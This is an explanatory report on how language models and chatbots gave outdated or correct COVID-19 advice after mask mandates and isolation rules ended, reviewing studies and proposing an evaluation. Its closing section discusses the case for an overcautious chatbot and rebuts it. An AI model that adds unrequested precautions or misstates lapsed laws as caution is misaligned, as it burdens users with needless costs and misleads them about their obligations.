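"Mask" was the most probable word in mid-2020, but it left the top three in the last quarter of the year and stayed out through 2021. Mask wearing stayed high, at 87% in November 2020 and 88% the following February, the highest figures Pew recorded. How often people write about a norm is therefore a poor guide to how many follow it.

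*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes a general reason for this mismatch, known as reporting bias, in which people leave many ordinary facts unstated and discuss unusual events at length. Carrying a mask was new to most Americans in the spring of 2020, but by the winter it may have become too routine to mention. The sentence is also about forgetting, so "mask" may have dropped down the list because people had learned to remember theirs.

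Reporting bias could make a lapsed norm hard for a model to unlearn, because when few people wear masks, hardly anyone writes that they went shopping without one. Unlike the Twitter sentence, a question about masks mentions them, so a model could draw on mask text from 2020 even if "mask" were no longer its top prediction in other contexts.

Other studies of Twitter had mixed results. *#MaskOn! #MaskOff! Digital polarization of mask-wearing in the United States during COVID-19*, which covers March to early August 2020, found that peaks in mask hashtags coincided with clusters of news headlines. Ferawati, She and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Mask-Wearing Behavior on Social Media*, used software to classify 1.1 million American tweets about masks from 2020 to 2022. They found no clear trend in opposition to masks, although regular mask wearing had fallen to 30% by May 2022. The tweets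 also contained little information about behaviour. At one stage the software identified only 46 of all the American tweets as coming from someone who was not wearing a mask.

Photographs followed behaviour more closely. *Mask images on Twitter increase during COVID-19 mandates, especially in Republican counties* measured what share of the people who posted pictures in a given week posted one showing a mask. In 2020 this share rose and fell with mask wearing in two national surveys. A photograph can show a mask that nobody thought worth mentioning, but a model trained only on text would miss it.

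The *TimeLMs* example is also only one sentence, which the researchers chose as an illustration, and "mask" could have been the fourth most probable word in any of the later versions. The models are small and do not give advice, and larger ones may be less affected by reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects, which people seldom state, and concluded that very large models can overcome some forms of the bias. A large chatbot might similarly infer that most people wore masks in early 2021 from text that rarely says so.

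### One word against the whole language

Across all tweets, the same models did worse on newer text, as language models usually do. Loureiro and colleagues measured this with pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for models that fill in blanks, and found that it rose by almost 10% after a year. The model whose training data ended in March 2020 did 13.68% worse on tweets from the end of 2021 than on tweets from the first quarter of 2020.

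The mask sentence did not follow this pattern. On tweets from the last quarter of 2020, the March 2020 version did 7.6% worse than the version trained up to that December, but both gave "bag", "purse" and "charger" for the mask sentence, in the same order. The September 2020 version, which predicted those tweets better overall than the March one, still put "mask" first. So a model that is more up to date in general can still be less up to date about one habit.

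Tweets from the start of the pandemic were also a partial exception to the overall pattern. On tweets from April to June 2020, the next two versions did about 2% worse than the version whose training data ended in June, even though they had received the same training plus more on later tweets. The extra training seems to have weakened what they had learned about the first wave.

Chatbots probably lose old patterns more slowly than this. Training for each quarterly version ended with the newest tweets, whereas pretraining usually mixes text from many dates. Loureiro and colleagues also trained a model on all the tweets from 2020 and 2021 together. It did about 3% better than the final quarterly version on tweets from early 2020, and slightly worse on those from the end of 2021. Mixing the dates preserved more information from the early pandemic, the period that matters for outdated mask advice.

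The published predictions stop before the last state mandates ended, but the series continued. The *TimeLMs* page of Cardiff NLP, a research group at Cardiff University, lists versions trained up to the end of March, June, September and December 2022. The training data for the first of these ends six days after Hawaii lifted its mandate. The page lists no versions for 2023. In *Tweet Insights*, Loureiro, Rezaee and colleagues (2023) explain that Twitter had closed the academic service that supplied the tweets. Anyone can download the 2022 versions and try the same sentence, which would show whether "mask" returned as a prediction during the first Omicron wave.

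### Lasting changes, temporary rules and rules that return

Pew's results up to February 2021 were consistent with mask wearing becoming a lasting habit, and they alone gave no sign that it would fall. Some pandemic habits did last. Deseret News (2025) reports that many Americans still work from home at least part of the time. A model can learn about a lasting change from text written after it. As usual, a model from 2019 stays wrong about such a change, while one from 2021 remains roughly right.

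A drop in mentions does not show whether a change has lasted. Loureiro and colleagues tracked the words "parasite" and "folklore" through 2020 in the *Tweet Insights* data. "Parasite" became much more common in February, when the film *Parasite* won four Oscars. Within about three months, people were using the word about as often as before, and again mostly to discuss disease. "Folklore" became more common in July, when Taylor Swift announced her album *Folklore*. Its use also fell back, but it kept its new association with music. The norm of wearing masks may also have partly lasted, since many Americans still think it is important to wear one in a crowd when they have cold-like symptoms.

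A model trained before a temporary rule ended can work out that the rule has lapsed if it knows the planned end date, any extensions and today's date. Medicare's telehealth arrangements, for example, were due to run through December 2024, so a model trained in 2023 could have warned a user in 2025 that they might have ended. The public health emergency, however, was renewed for 90 days at a time, and a model that took the first term as final would have put its end three years too early.

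When a rule may return, the right advice depends on local conditions at the time. In July 2021, for example, the CDC advised vaccinated people to wear masks indoors where transmission was substantial or high. A model can learn such a rule from old text, but to apply it, the model needs current information about local conditions and about any change to the rule itself. The CDC made such a change in February 2022, when it gave more weight to the strain on hospitals.

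A language model cannot rely on the time of year to predict mask wearing, even though Nylund and colleagues found seasonal patterns in news. Masks returned with the Delta variant in the summer of 2021 and again with Omicron that winter. It also would not be safe for a model to learn that people have stopped wearing masks for good. If a new outbreak returned mask wearing to its January 2022 level, a model reflecting October 2024 would underestimate it by 57 points.

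Some advice depends on the user's own health. In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, 74% of Americans rated it extremely or very important to keep away from vulnerable people while ill with what seems like a cold. A chatbot can apply that norm by asking whether the user is ill and who they plan to see, without local infection figures.

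## What did chatbots tell people about COVID-19 precautions after the rules ended?

Nobody appears to have published a study that answers this question directly. The closest evidence comes from people who tested chatbots on COVID-19 or travel health for other reasons, mostly in 2023. None reported a chatbot saying that a lapsed mandate was still in force, but few asked questions that would have revealed this error. They mainly documented missing knowledge, such as ChatGPT's failure to describe the Omicron variant.

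### What the missing study would look like

In the study, researchers would ask dated versions of several chatbots the same questions about masks, distancing, testing and isolation. Scorers would compare each reply with the law, official guidance and social norms where the user lived on the day of the reply. The table shows a possible answer key for an American user in summer 2024.

| Question | What it tests | Outdated reply | Correct reply in summer 2024 |
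|---|---|---|---|
| Do I have to wear a mask on a domestic flight? | Mandate | Yes, under a federal order | No, a judge voided the order in April 2022 |
| Does my private insurer have to cover COVID-19 tests free of charge? | Mandate | Yes | No, the federal requirement ended in May 2023 |
| I have COVID-19. How long should I stay home? | Guidance | At least five days | Until you have had 24 hours of improving symptoms and no fever, then take precautions such as distancing for five days |
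| Will most people in a shop be wearing masks? | Social norm | Yes | No, only about 4% wore one regularly that autumn |

The answer key would need a new column for each date on which the right answer changed, and sometimes for a single state. Scorers would also have to separate legal requirements from recommendations, because a reply can describe the guidance correctly but misstate the law.

Some wrong replies were never correct, so they are not evidence that a chatbot learned outdated rules. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) separates the two kinds of error with multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines. The options include the current recommendation, outdated ones, and distractors that are incorrect or irrelevant. Smaller models chose the distractors more often than larger ones, so some of their errors probably come from not knowing the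 subject rather than from knowing an old version of it.

The same tests suggest that models' knowledge of medical guidelines declines more gradually than the knowledge of news that *LLMLagBench* measured. Accuracy fell in a roughly straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. If pandemic guidance follows this pattern, a model could be unreliable about the 2022 changes even though its training text covers them.

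A good study would also help find the cause of an outdated reply. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) describes a suitable method. Researchers ask a model for the current recommendation on a clinical topic under several conditions. In one, the model gets only the topic. In another, it also gets the earlier recommendation, and in a third, evidence from the updated guideline is added as well.

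A researcher could ask about masks for the wedding couple with no background, then with the CDC's July 2021 advice, and then with the text of its February 2022 change as well. If the old advice alone made more replies outdated, that would show how easily old text can lead a model to repeat an earlier rule. If a model still gave the old answer with the newer text in the prompt, missing knowledge could not be the reason.

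Chatbots change while keeping the same name, so the model versions need dates. *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, by Washington and Yilma, describes a small test at KFF, an American health policy organisation. Yilma asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot about the same 11 false health claims in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. In the first round, ChatGPT said there was still some debate about whether the drug ivermectin was effective against COVID-19. In the later rounds, it labelled more of the claims false.

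In 2023, ChatGPT also named agencies such as the CDC only for questions about COVID-19 or vaccines, but by 2024 it named institutions on a wider range of health topics. KFF presents this as one user's experience, not generalizable research. The test also covered misinformation rather than precautions, so it shows only that one version's results may not hold for the next.

Researchers could still run part of the missing study on older models such as Llama 2, which anyone can download. ChatGPT's 2023 behavior is harder to reproduce, because the version sold to developers may not match it.

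Saved conversations could fill some of that gap. The Washington Post's *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'* draws on a collection of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. A journalist picked a dozen medical ones and asked Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, to grade the advice. Those chats date from June 2024 to July 2025 and include at least one about COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The mask mandates and the five-day isolation advice had ended by June 2024, so any reply in the collection that treated them as current would be outdated. Searching the collection for "mask" and "isolate" would be an easy way to start.

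### Tests with the wrong answer key

The largest test of ChatGPT on COVID-19 used the World Health Organization (WHO) as its standard. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Potential and Limitations of ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0*, took 487 questions from the WHO's website on subjects including prevention, vaccination and travel. They asked both versions of ChatGPT each question in a new chat, so that earlier questions could not influence the reply. The paper cites case counts from 1 June 2023, which suggests the work dates from around the middle of that year.

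Two doctors from Chinese hospitals scored the replies from 0 to 5 against the WHO's own answers, without knowing which version of ChatGPT had written each reply. ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 3.47 for accuracy and ChatGPT 4.0 averaged 4.15. A score of 3 means a few things are wrong or irrelevant, and 4 means the reply is mostly correct. The two doctors' scores were highly consistent with each other.

These scores are respectable, but they measure agreement with WHO pages, so they can't show whether the advice was outdated. If a page still carried advice from 2021, ChatGPT would earn full marks for repeating it and lose marks for giving newer advice. The WHO revises its pages at different times, so a set of 487 answers may well include both outdated answers that earned full marks and newer ones that lost marks.

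Even an up-to-date WHO page would be a poor standard for judging advice to the wedding couple, because the WHO writes for every country and mask rules and habits vary from place to place.

An average over so many questions would also hide a cluster of bad answers. If 20 replies about masks and distancing had scored 0 and the other 467 had averaged 4.15, the overall average would still have been 3.98. A reader who saw the model rated "mostly correct" would have no reason to suspect a problem with its answers about masks.

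Wang and colleagues also used a language model called BERT to measure how similar in meaning each reply was to the WHO's text. The average similarity was 0.83 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 0.85 for ChatGPT 4.0, where 1 means identical. This measure is less useful than the doctors' scores for detecting outdated rules. "Masks are required on trains" and "masks are no longer required on trains" are about the same subject and share almost all their words, so they could be rated as similar. The researchers caution that the method can miss subtle differences in meaning.

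Wang and colleagues published the full replies from their test in supplementary files, so anyone could rescore the ones on masks and travel against the rules of mid-2023. That would cover only one period and two models, but it would be the first direct measurement. The replies almost never named a source, so a user could not have told whether a recommendation came from 2020 or 2021.

The answer key is a bigger problem in a later comparison of four chatbots. In *A Comparative Study of the Accuracy and Readability of Responses*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and two Chinese chatbots, Kimi and Ernie Bot, 53 questions from a CDC guide to COVID-19. They downloaded the guide in February 2025, but the CDC had issued it in August 2020. Seven questions were about how the virus spreads and how to prevent it, and six were about testing and diagnosis.

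The researchers defined "accuracy" as similarity to the guide's text, which they measured with a method called SimHash. Kimi averaged 0.646, ChatGPT 0.63, Ernie Bot 0.627 and Gemini 0.59. A chatbot would have earned the highest possible score by reciting the 2020 guide word for word, and would have lost points for giving 2025 advice wherever the advice had changed. Gemini may have scored lowest because it was the most up to date or because it phrased things differently, and we can't tell which from the scores.

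Liang and colleagues then checked the scores with a survey of 54 people, most of them undergraduates. The participants rated replies to five of the questions on criteria that included consistency with official CDC guidance. ChatGPT scored highest on consistency, at 4.15 out of 5, and Gemini lowest, at 3.67. The survey set the replies beside the guide's own answers, so it has the same flaw as the scores, and any agreement between the two is about which replies resemble a document from 2020.

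The researchers list their reliance on the 2020 guide as a limitation and plan to use newer material. They offer their data on request. Scoring the chatbots' replies from early 2025 against the CDC's guidance at that time would show whether they still recommended five days of isolation a year after the CDC had dropped it. The current comparison does not document any outdated mandate, guidance or norm.

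### How long to isolate

Isolation is a promising subject for a test, because the answer is often a number of days and that number changes. The closest test is *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Infection Prevention and Control Consultations?* (Ross, Brust and colleagues, 2024), which selected 31 questions from those that staff had put to the infection-control programme at the University of Iowa's hospitals in 2022. Sixteen were about how long to isolate someone, and nine were about health workers who had been exposed to an infection.

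The team put the questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bing AI and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. Two hospital epidemiologists and an infection-control specialist scored the replies. Most of the tools did worse on isolation than on other subjects. The lowest-scoring tool on isolation gave acceptably accurate replies to 12 of 16 questions (75%).

Outdated guidance could explain this, but so could other factors. Hospitals isolate patients for many infections besides COVID-19, and each has its own rules. Isolation periods are also exact figures, which a model may get wrong even when they have not changed for years. A wrong reply is outdated only if it matches an earlier recommendation, and the acceptability scores do not record whether it does.

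Newer models did much better. *A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models* (Abosi, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test by largely the same team. Four models answered common infection-control questions, and 98.9% of the replies were acceptably accurate. With so few errors, the models can't have given much outdated isolation advice, at least in answer to the kind of question that hospital staff ask. Members of the public ask different questions and follow separate guidance.

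### Lessons and policy

Two tests from May 2023 were close to the end of the rules, but neither involved a person asking a chatbot what to do. On 8 May, three days before the US public health emergency expired, the news agency UPI published a commentary by Carter Price, a senior mathematician at the research organisation RAND, who had asked ChatGPT for some key takeaways from the pandemic.

ChatGPT made five points. Four were about public health systems, scientific research, inequality and cooperation between countries. The fifth was about personal responsibility. There, ChatGPT wrote that masks, distancing and hand hygiene "can all help reduce the transmission of the virus" and that vaccination was also an important tool.

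The reply contains no outdated mandate, guidance or norm, because it includes no statement that anyone must or should wear a mask and no claim about what most people do. Price asked about the lessons of the pandemic, and a model with perfect knowledge of 2023 would probably have mentioned masks too. The reply is in the present tense, however, so a reader in May 2023 could have taken it as current advice.

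Price thought ChatGPT gave a fair summary of the consensus, but that readers had no way to check it. When he asked for sources, ChatGPT produced three references that appeared to be invented. He also disputed its claim that countries with strong public health systems had generally done better, since many poor countries with weak systems fared well because their populations were young.

He described the reply as a blend of what people had written about COVID-19 and about lessons learned. That fits the idea that a lot of text about precautions makes a model more likely to mention them, but one reply isn't enough to test it. A better test would have been to ask the same chatbot, on the same day, whether to wear a mask to the supermarket.

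The other test followed the WHO's decision on 5 May 2023 to end its global emergency. In a letter to a surgery journal, *WHO declares the end of the COVID-19 global health emergency* (2023), doctors and researchers reported what GPT-4 said about the decision. GPT-4's training text ended well before 2023, so the news probably came from their questions.

GPT-4 replied that the end of the emergency did not necessarily mean the disease was no longer a health threat. It then made nine recommendations for managing COVID-19 in the long term, including surveillance, vaccination, public health measures and mental health support. The letter compares these with the ten recommendations in a WHO plan from the same week and finds GPT-4's list more comprehensive.

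These are recommendations to governments, and most would have been uncontroversial in May 2023. A lapsed rule could easily appear only under the heading "Public health measures". The letter also lists seven lessons for surgeons that GPT-4 produced, including protective equipment and testing patients before operations, but hospital precautions followed separate rules. The letter therefore has no clear example of outdated advice. It does suggest that GPT-4, when told an emergency had ended, could take that into account without treating the danger as over.

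### Omicron and Paxlovid

The best-documented errors involve information missing from the training text. Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 the WHO's question "What is the Omicron variant?", and neither could answer it properly. Scientists first reported Omicron to the WHO on 24 November 2021, about two months after the training text ended. ChatGPT 4.0 listed the variants covered in its training text and described how the virus might mutate, which the researchers considered more helpful than ChatGPT 3.5's reply.

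On this question, ChatGPT left out Omicron but did not present a lapsed rule as current. The omission could still affect advice on precautions, because a model whose information stops at the delta variant lacks data on the wave that followed and the lower hospital admissions after it.

An answer that omits a treatment could do more harm. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) used messages that patients had sent to their doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A physician chose ten from the first week of March 2023 and rephrased them. In one, a vaccinated patient had just tested positive for COVID-19 and had a cough, a dry throat, tiredness and a slight headache. The patient asked whether there was anything else to do.

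The patient's doctor asked when the symptoms had started, because that determined whether the patient could take the antiviral drug Paxlovid. The replies from ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 did not mention the drug. It had been available since December 2021, so the researchers suspected that ChatGPT's training text was too old to cover it. Patients have only about five days after symptoms start to get the treatment, so someone who relied on ChatGPT might have missed it.

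Four primary care physicians rated the replies to all ten messages without knowing who or what had written them. They tended to agree that ChatGPT's replies were accurate, and rated them higher overall than the real doctors' replies. As with the WHO questions, one answer had an important gap despite the good average.

The same project also found outdated guidance on a different illness. A patient travelling to Mexico asked for medicine in case of diarrhoea, and one of the generated replies chose the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. The researchers considered this outdated because newer CDC travel guidance recommended azithromycin as an alternative to that class of drug. They had trained two models of their own, partly on half a million messages and replies from 2022 and early 2023. In those messages, they found that some doctors had prescribed against the guideline and some patients had asked for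 a particular drug.

So a model can also learn old guidance from recent text, if the people writing it have not changed their habits. This could have happened with COVID-19 if, for example, clinics were still giving patients the 2021 isolation advice in late 2022, which would have increased the old rule's share of the newer text. Nobody seems to have checked whether it did.

### Travel advice

In the most careful test of chatbots' travel advice, ChatGPT did not bring up COVID-19. A chatbot whose advice was stuck in 2021 should have, because masks were then compulsory on planes and in American airports. Ngiam, Koh and colleagues, infectious disease specialists in Singapore, report the test in *Artificial intelligence models for pre-travel consultation and advice* (2023). They asked ChatGPT 19 common questions about general travel health, vaccinations and malaria, and compared the replies with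 the 2024 edition of the CDC's travel handbook and with a commercial database for travel clinics.

One of the questions Ngiam and colleagues asked ChatGPT was how to avoid falling sick overseas, where advice to wear a mask would have been natural. They report that ChatGPT did not mention COVID-19 precautions unless they asked about them. When they did, its answer included a warning that its information was from September 2021 and did not include the latest recommendations. The specialists considered it a weakness that ChatGPT did not mention the precautions unprompted.

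They suggest that ChatGPT left it out because recent outbreaks are not a traditional part of travel advice. Most writing about travel health covers food, water, mosquitoes and vaccines, and much of it predates 2020. A model that draws on that text would give advice similar to what a travel clinic gave in 2019.

In the spring of 2023, a reporter for the Canadian travel trade site PAX News wrote about asking ChatGPT to plan a European holiday for that July. ChatGPT produced a two-week sightseeing itinerary from London to Rome, then revised it for a traveller who wanted luxury. Its output also included a reminder to check visa requirements and any COVID-19 travel restrictions before booking.

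In this case, ChatGPT's answer mentioned pandemic restrictions without prompting. The reminder may have been left over from 2021, when such restrictions were common, but it included no claim that any were in force. A user who followed its advice to check would have learned the current rules. At worst, checking would have taken a few minutes. The reminder was not an outdated mandate or outdated guidance, although it does suggest that ChatGPT still associated travel with pandemic rules.

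Both replies about COVID-19 therefore included either a date or a suggestion to check. ChatGPT handled other outdated information in a similar way. *Can a robot book your holiday?*, an article in the British consumer magazine Which?, reports that ChatGPT wrongly said there were no direct flights from Birmingham to the Greek island of Kefalonia, but disclosed its September 2021 cutoff and advised checking with the airlines. These replies don't show whether people act on such notices.

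These tests are weak evidence against the idea that chatbots routinely presented lapsed rules as current. Ngiam and colleagues used one chatbot and did not repeat their questions, and the holiday plan came from a single conversation. If one in ten replies to questions about COVID-19 precautions had stated a lapsed rule as fact, a tester who asked one question would have had a 90% chance of not seeing this error, and a tester who asked ten would have had a 35% chance.

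## When was cautious advice outdated, and when was it still right?

ChatGPT's reply to Carter Price in May 2023 recommended caution without being out of date. Whether a cautious reply is outdated depends on the kind of claim it makes.

### Four claims about masks

A chatbot advising a user to wear a mask might say "masks are required", "health authorities recommend masks", "people will expect you to wear one" or "a mask lowers your risk". A claim about a requirement can become false in a single day, as it did for air passengers on 18 April 2022. A claim about official advice stays true until the agency revises the advice, which may be long after the mandate ends. Expectations fade gradually, and faster in some places than in others.

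Advice that masks lower risk didn't become outdated when mask rules were repealed, because the repeal didn't change how the virus spreads. In December 2022 the CDC still advised travellers that a high-quality mask, properly worn, protects the wearer and the people nearby. It considered masks most useful in crowded or poorly ventilated places, such as the jetway to a plane. Better evidence could change that advice, and Americans already disagree about it. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, 92% of Democrats but only 44% of Republicans believed that masks are at least somewhat effective at protecting the wearer.

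How much a mask helps also depends on who might be infected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unmasked guest at a party has a 2% chance of catching COVID-19 and that a mask prevents a quarter of those infections. Masks then prevent one infection for every 200 guests who wear them. If one infection in 1,000 puts a healthy guest in hospital, 200,000 healthy guests would have to wear masks to prevent one hospital stay. If the figure is one in 20 for people with weak immune systems, 4,000 of them would have to wear masks. The benefit is 50 times larger for the vulnerable group, even though the mask works equally well for both.

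Advice from a model trained in 2021 could be right that a mask lowers risk but overstate how much that matters for most people. The CDC estimates that 22% of people aged 16 and over had antibodies against the virus in January 2021, compared with 98% in the third quarter of 2023. Infections had become less dangerous but not rare. In August 2023, 14.6% of tests were positive, similar to the peaks of earlier years.

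### Five cases from June 2023

For most everyday situations in June 2023, the official standard was CDC's *COVID-19 by County* (2023), updated on 11 May, which tied mask advice to the level of hospital admissions in each county. At the high level, CDC advised everyone to wear a high-quality mask. At the medium level, it advised people at high risk to wear one indoors in public, and people in contact with them to consider testing and wearing a mask. At the low level, masks were a personal choice.

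Citing the CDC's dashboard, Asheville FM (2023) reported that almost 100% of US counties had low COVID-19 hospital admissions in the week ending 10 June. HealthDay's *U.S. COVID Hospitalizations Reach Record Low* (2023) reported 8,256 hospitalizations in late May, the lowest since tracking began in 2020.

| Case | Did a rule require a mask? | Did the CDC recommend one? | Would others expect one? | What affected the risk |
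|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic flight | No | Yes in December 2022, with separate travel advice in May 2023 | Seldom | Crowding and ventilation, especially while boarding |
| Wedding | Only if the venue, town or hosts had one | Not in nearly all counties | Seldom | Crowding, ventilation and frail guests |
| Office | Only if the employer had one | Not in nearly all counties | Seldom | Whether a colleague was ill |
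| Hospital visit | Often, in some areas of the building | It left the decision to the hospital | Depended on the hospital | Vulnerable patients |
| Dinner with a friend who has a weak immune system | No | Not at the low level | Depended on the friend | The friend's health, recent symptoms and exposure |

For air travel, the advice "you must wear a mask" was more than a year out of date. The rule still had majority support just before a court ended it. *Majority of Americans want masks for travelers* (2022), carried by AllSides, reports a poll completed just before the ruling, in which 56% of Americans favoured requiring masks on planes, trains and public transport and 24% were opposed. By May 2023, though, most Americans never wore a mask in public, so a passenger had little reason to expect the person in the next seat to wear one. A traveller who wanted to lower the risk could still sensibly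 wear a mask in a packed jetway.

The couple planning a wedding didn't need a general mask rule either. A chatbot could have helped them more by asking whether any guest was frail and suggesting that anyone who felt ill stay away. Advice to move the party outdoors or open the windows would still have been right, because it depended on how the virus spreads and not on a public health order.

Most offices had stopped requiring masks by April 2022. In a survey that month, 22% of people said their employer required them, down 17 points from March (Fortune, 2022). A chatbot could not know the rule at a particular firm, so it should have told users that they probably didn't need a mask at work but should check with their employer.

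For an office worker who had just tested positive in June 2023, cautious advice was still current nearly everywhere outside Oregon, because the CDC still recommended at least five days of isolation. According to The Day's *CDC officially drops five-day COVID isolation guidelines*, the agency had last updated that advice in December 2021, three months after GPT-3.5's training text ended. GPT-3.5 could therefore have given outdated advice about isolation even while the five-day recommendation was in effect.

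Chatbots that told people they needed a mask were most likely to be right about hospital visits. California ended its mask mandate for health care settings on 3 April 2023, but state officials encouraged hospitals to write their own policies, as KPBS's *California drops mask mandate but policies at local hospitals vary* (2023) reported. In May the CDC stopped tying its advice on universal masking to local transmission and told facilities to assess their own risks, according to the Oklahoma Hospital Association's *CDC updates masking guidelines for health care facilities* (2023). The CDC still recommended masks for everyone in a unit with an outbreak.

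Hospitals made different decisions about masks. Advisory Board (2023) described an Oregon clinic that now asked only people with symptoms to wear them, and a Nebraska hospital that had dropped its policy partly because patients asked it to. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA relaxes masking at health care facilities* (2023) announced on 30 May that most clinical areas would no longer require masks, but that staff, patients and visitors still had to wear them in high-risk areas. One Brooklyn Health, a New York hospital group, made masks optional except for staff and visitors entering an inpatient's room. A visitor who trusted a chatbot that said "mask rules are over" could have been stopped from entering a ward.

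For the dinner, good advice was more cautious than official advice. At the low hospital level, the CDC did not suggest a mask or a test before seeing a high-risk friend, though it did at the medium level. But hospital admissions are a poor guide to whether a particular guest is infected. The CDC estimates that more than half of transmission comes from people without symptoms at the time, so feeling well was only partly reassuring. Home tests are less reliable early in an infection, but a careful guest could still have taken one, postponed after a known exposure, and asked the friend what felt safe. Because nobody can eat in a mask, opening windows or eating outside would have helped more.

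### The dispute over the March 2024 guidance

Experts continued to disagree after the CDC replaced its five-day isolation advice with symptom-based advice in March 2024. In a background document, the CDC argued that COVID-19 deaths had fallen by more than 90% from January 2022 and that people with a cough seldom know which virus they have. In one of its surveys, fewer than half of respondents said they would take a home COVID-19 test if they had cold symptoms. The agency also weighed the personal and social burdens of long isolation, including limited paid sick leave.

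Some physicians objected to the new guidance, which was based on a comparison with flu. Eric Topol, who directs the Scripps Research Translational Institute, rejected the comparison, telling CNN that COVID-19 is far more dangerous than flu, has no fixed season, is still evolving and has left tens of millions of people with long COVID. CNN's *CDC drops 5-day isolation guidance for COVID-19* gives his view some support, reporting about 75,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2023 and an estimated 21,000 flu deaths in the 2022–23 season. Zoey Thill, a family physician who volunteers with the advocacy group People's CDC, objected that the CDC had skipped a public comment period (Truthout's *Public Health Advocates Decry CDC's Weakened Pandemic Guidelines*).

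It is hard to tell how many doctors shared these objections. Wolters (2024) reported online opposition from doctors and nurses in *Doctors question CDC's updated COVID-19 isolation guidelines*, but named only one critic, the epidemiologist Eric Feigl-Ding, who found the new wording vague. Other critics were not clinicians. Maria Town, president of the American Association of People with Disabilities, pointed out that someone with COVID-19 but no fever can still infect people at high risk.

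The two sides agreed on much of the biology. Eleanor Murray, an epidemiologist at Boston University, objected that many people stay contagious for more than five days. The CDC wrote in its own document that most people stop being infectious at eight to ten days, so it asked for five days of precautions after the time at home. They disagreed about whether official advice should describe the safest behaviour or the safest behaviour that people are likely to adopt. Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, told TIME that many Americans had long since stopped paying attention to the guidance, and that a shorter period might persuade some of them to stay home at least while acutely ill.

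The CDC also pointed to Oregon, California and several countries that had shortened isolation earlier without a clear rise in infections or hospital admissions. This evidence is modest because California had changed its policy only a month before the week the CDC used for comparison, and many other things affect a state's infection rate. Also, if few people were isolating for five days anyway, dropping the advice would have changed little, whether or not isolation works.

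Several of the experts would have taken more precautions than the rule they were discussing required. Shortly before the change, TIME asked four of them what they would do if they caught COVID-19. Tara Bouton, an infectious disease doctor who thought looser guidance was reasonable, would stay home for around five days because she was able to and because she saw patients with weak immune systems. Osterholm would do the same and then wear an N95 mask. Murray would wait for her symptoms to clear and for two negative tests, and the science communicator Lucky Tran would stay home for ten days.

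After March 2024, a chatbot was wrong to tell users that the CDC still recommended five days of isolation. It could still suggest five days to someone with enough sick leave and a vulnerable relative, as long as it presented this as a cautious choice and not as official advice.

### Giving up a practice without condemning it

The public also had mixed views. In 2024, 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center that masking in crowds when ill is extremely or very important, with 60% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans saying so. The gap between the parties was nearly as wide on taking a COVID-19 test when ill (57% and 25%), but narrower on staying home from work or school (56% and 37%) and on avoiding vulnerable people (84% and 63%).

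Hardly anyone in the same survey regularly wore a mask in stores. This doesn't contradict the other result, because one question was about everyday behaviour and the other was about what a sick person should do. A chatbot would have been wrong to tell a healthy shopper in 2024 to expect most people in the store to be masked. But it could correctly have told someone with a cough that many people would appreciate them wearing a mask on a crowded train, although fewer Republicans would.

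Most people who stopped wearing masks don't seem to think the old rules were a mistake. In the YouGov poll of 1,134 adult citizens, 68% said that requiring masks indoors in public had been the right decision, including 89% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans, and 58% would favour requiring them again in another serious pandemic. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2024), 70% said mask requirements in stores and businesses had generally been a good idea.

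Support for mask mandates was much lower by the time the mandates were ending. A survey Fortune reported in April 2022 found that, for the first time, less than half of Americans wanted their state or local government to require masks in all public places, down from 67% in January. The pollsters asked different questions of different people, but the results fit the view that a rule that is right during an emergency can be wrong to keep afterward.

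Approval also depends on what pollsters ask. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in January 2026 whether the federal government had overreacted to the pandemic in ways that did more harm than good, and 41% said yes while 45% said no. A model would misdescribe American opinion by presenting mask mandates as uncontroversial or by treating their end as proof that the public had rejected them.

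### Is too much caution a cheap mistake?

One defense of an overcautious chatbot is that an unnecessary mask causes an hour of mild discomfort, while a missed precaution could put a cancer patient in hospital. The chatbot usually doesn't know who else will be in the room, and the user may not know who is infected. On this view, a model that sometimes recommends a mask when none is needed does little harm.

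The argument is fairly strong for masks, but it does not extend to every precaution. If 1,000 people with COVID-19 start to improve after two days, the March 2024 guidance allows them to leave home after the third day. If they all follow a chatbot's advice to stay home for five, they lose another 2,000 days in total. Some of those days would prevent infections, because some of the people are still contagious, but the burden is no longer trivial. Bouton called the ability to isolate "a privilege", because long isolation is hardest on people who have to work in person.

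Employers and parents had made similar complaints about the five-day advice. CNN reported that employers in industries short of workers, such as hospitality and health care, found it burdensome, and that some parents thought it disrupted school and child care unnecessarily. People at high risk thought five days was too short. Relaxing the advice also has drawbacks. Murray feared that businesses would use the new guidance to limit paid leave, and the experts in Salon's *Not the flu* (2024) agreed that the change should have come with paid time off. Your Local Epidemiologist, in *CDC updates isolation guidance*, shared the worry about employers but argued that isolation advice was the wrong way to secure sick leave.

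False statements about the law are harder to excuse as caution, because a chatbot can recommend a mask without misstating the law. A passenger who believes that the transport order still applies may confront other passengers or complain to the crew, and a misinformed shop owner may turn customers away. Weidinger and colleagues count bad legal and medical advice among the harms of language models.

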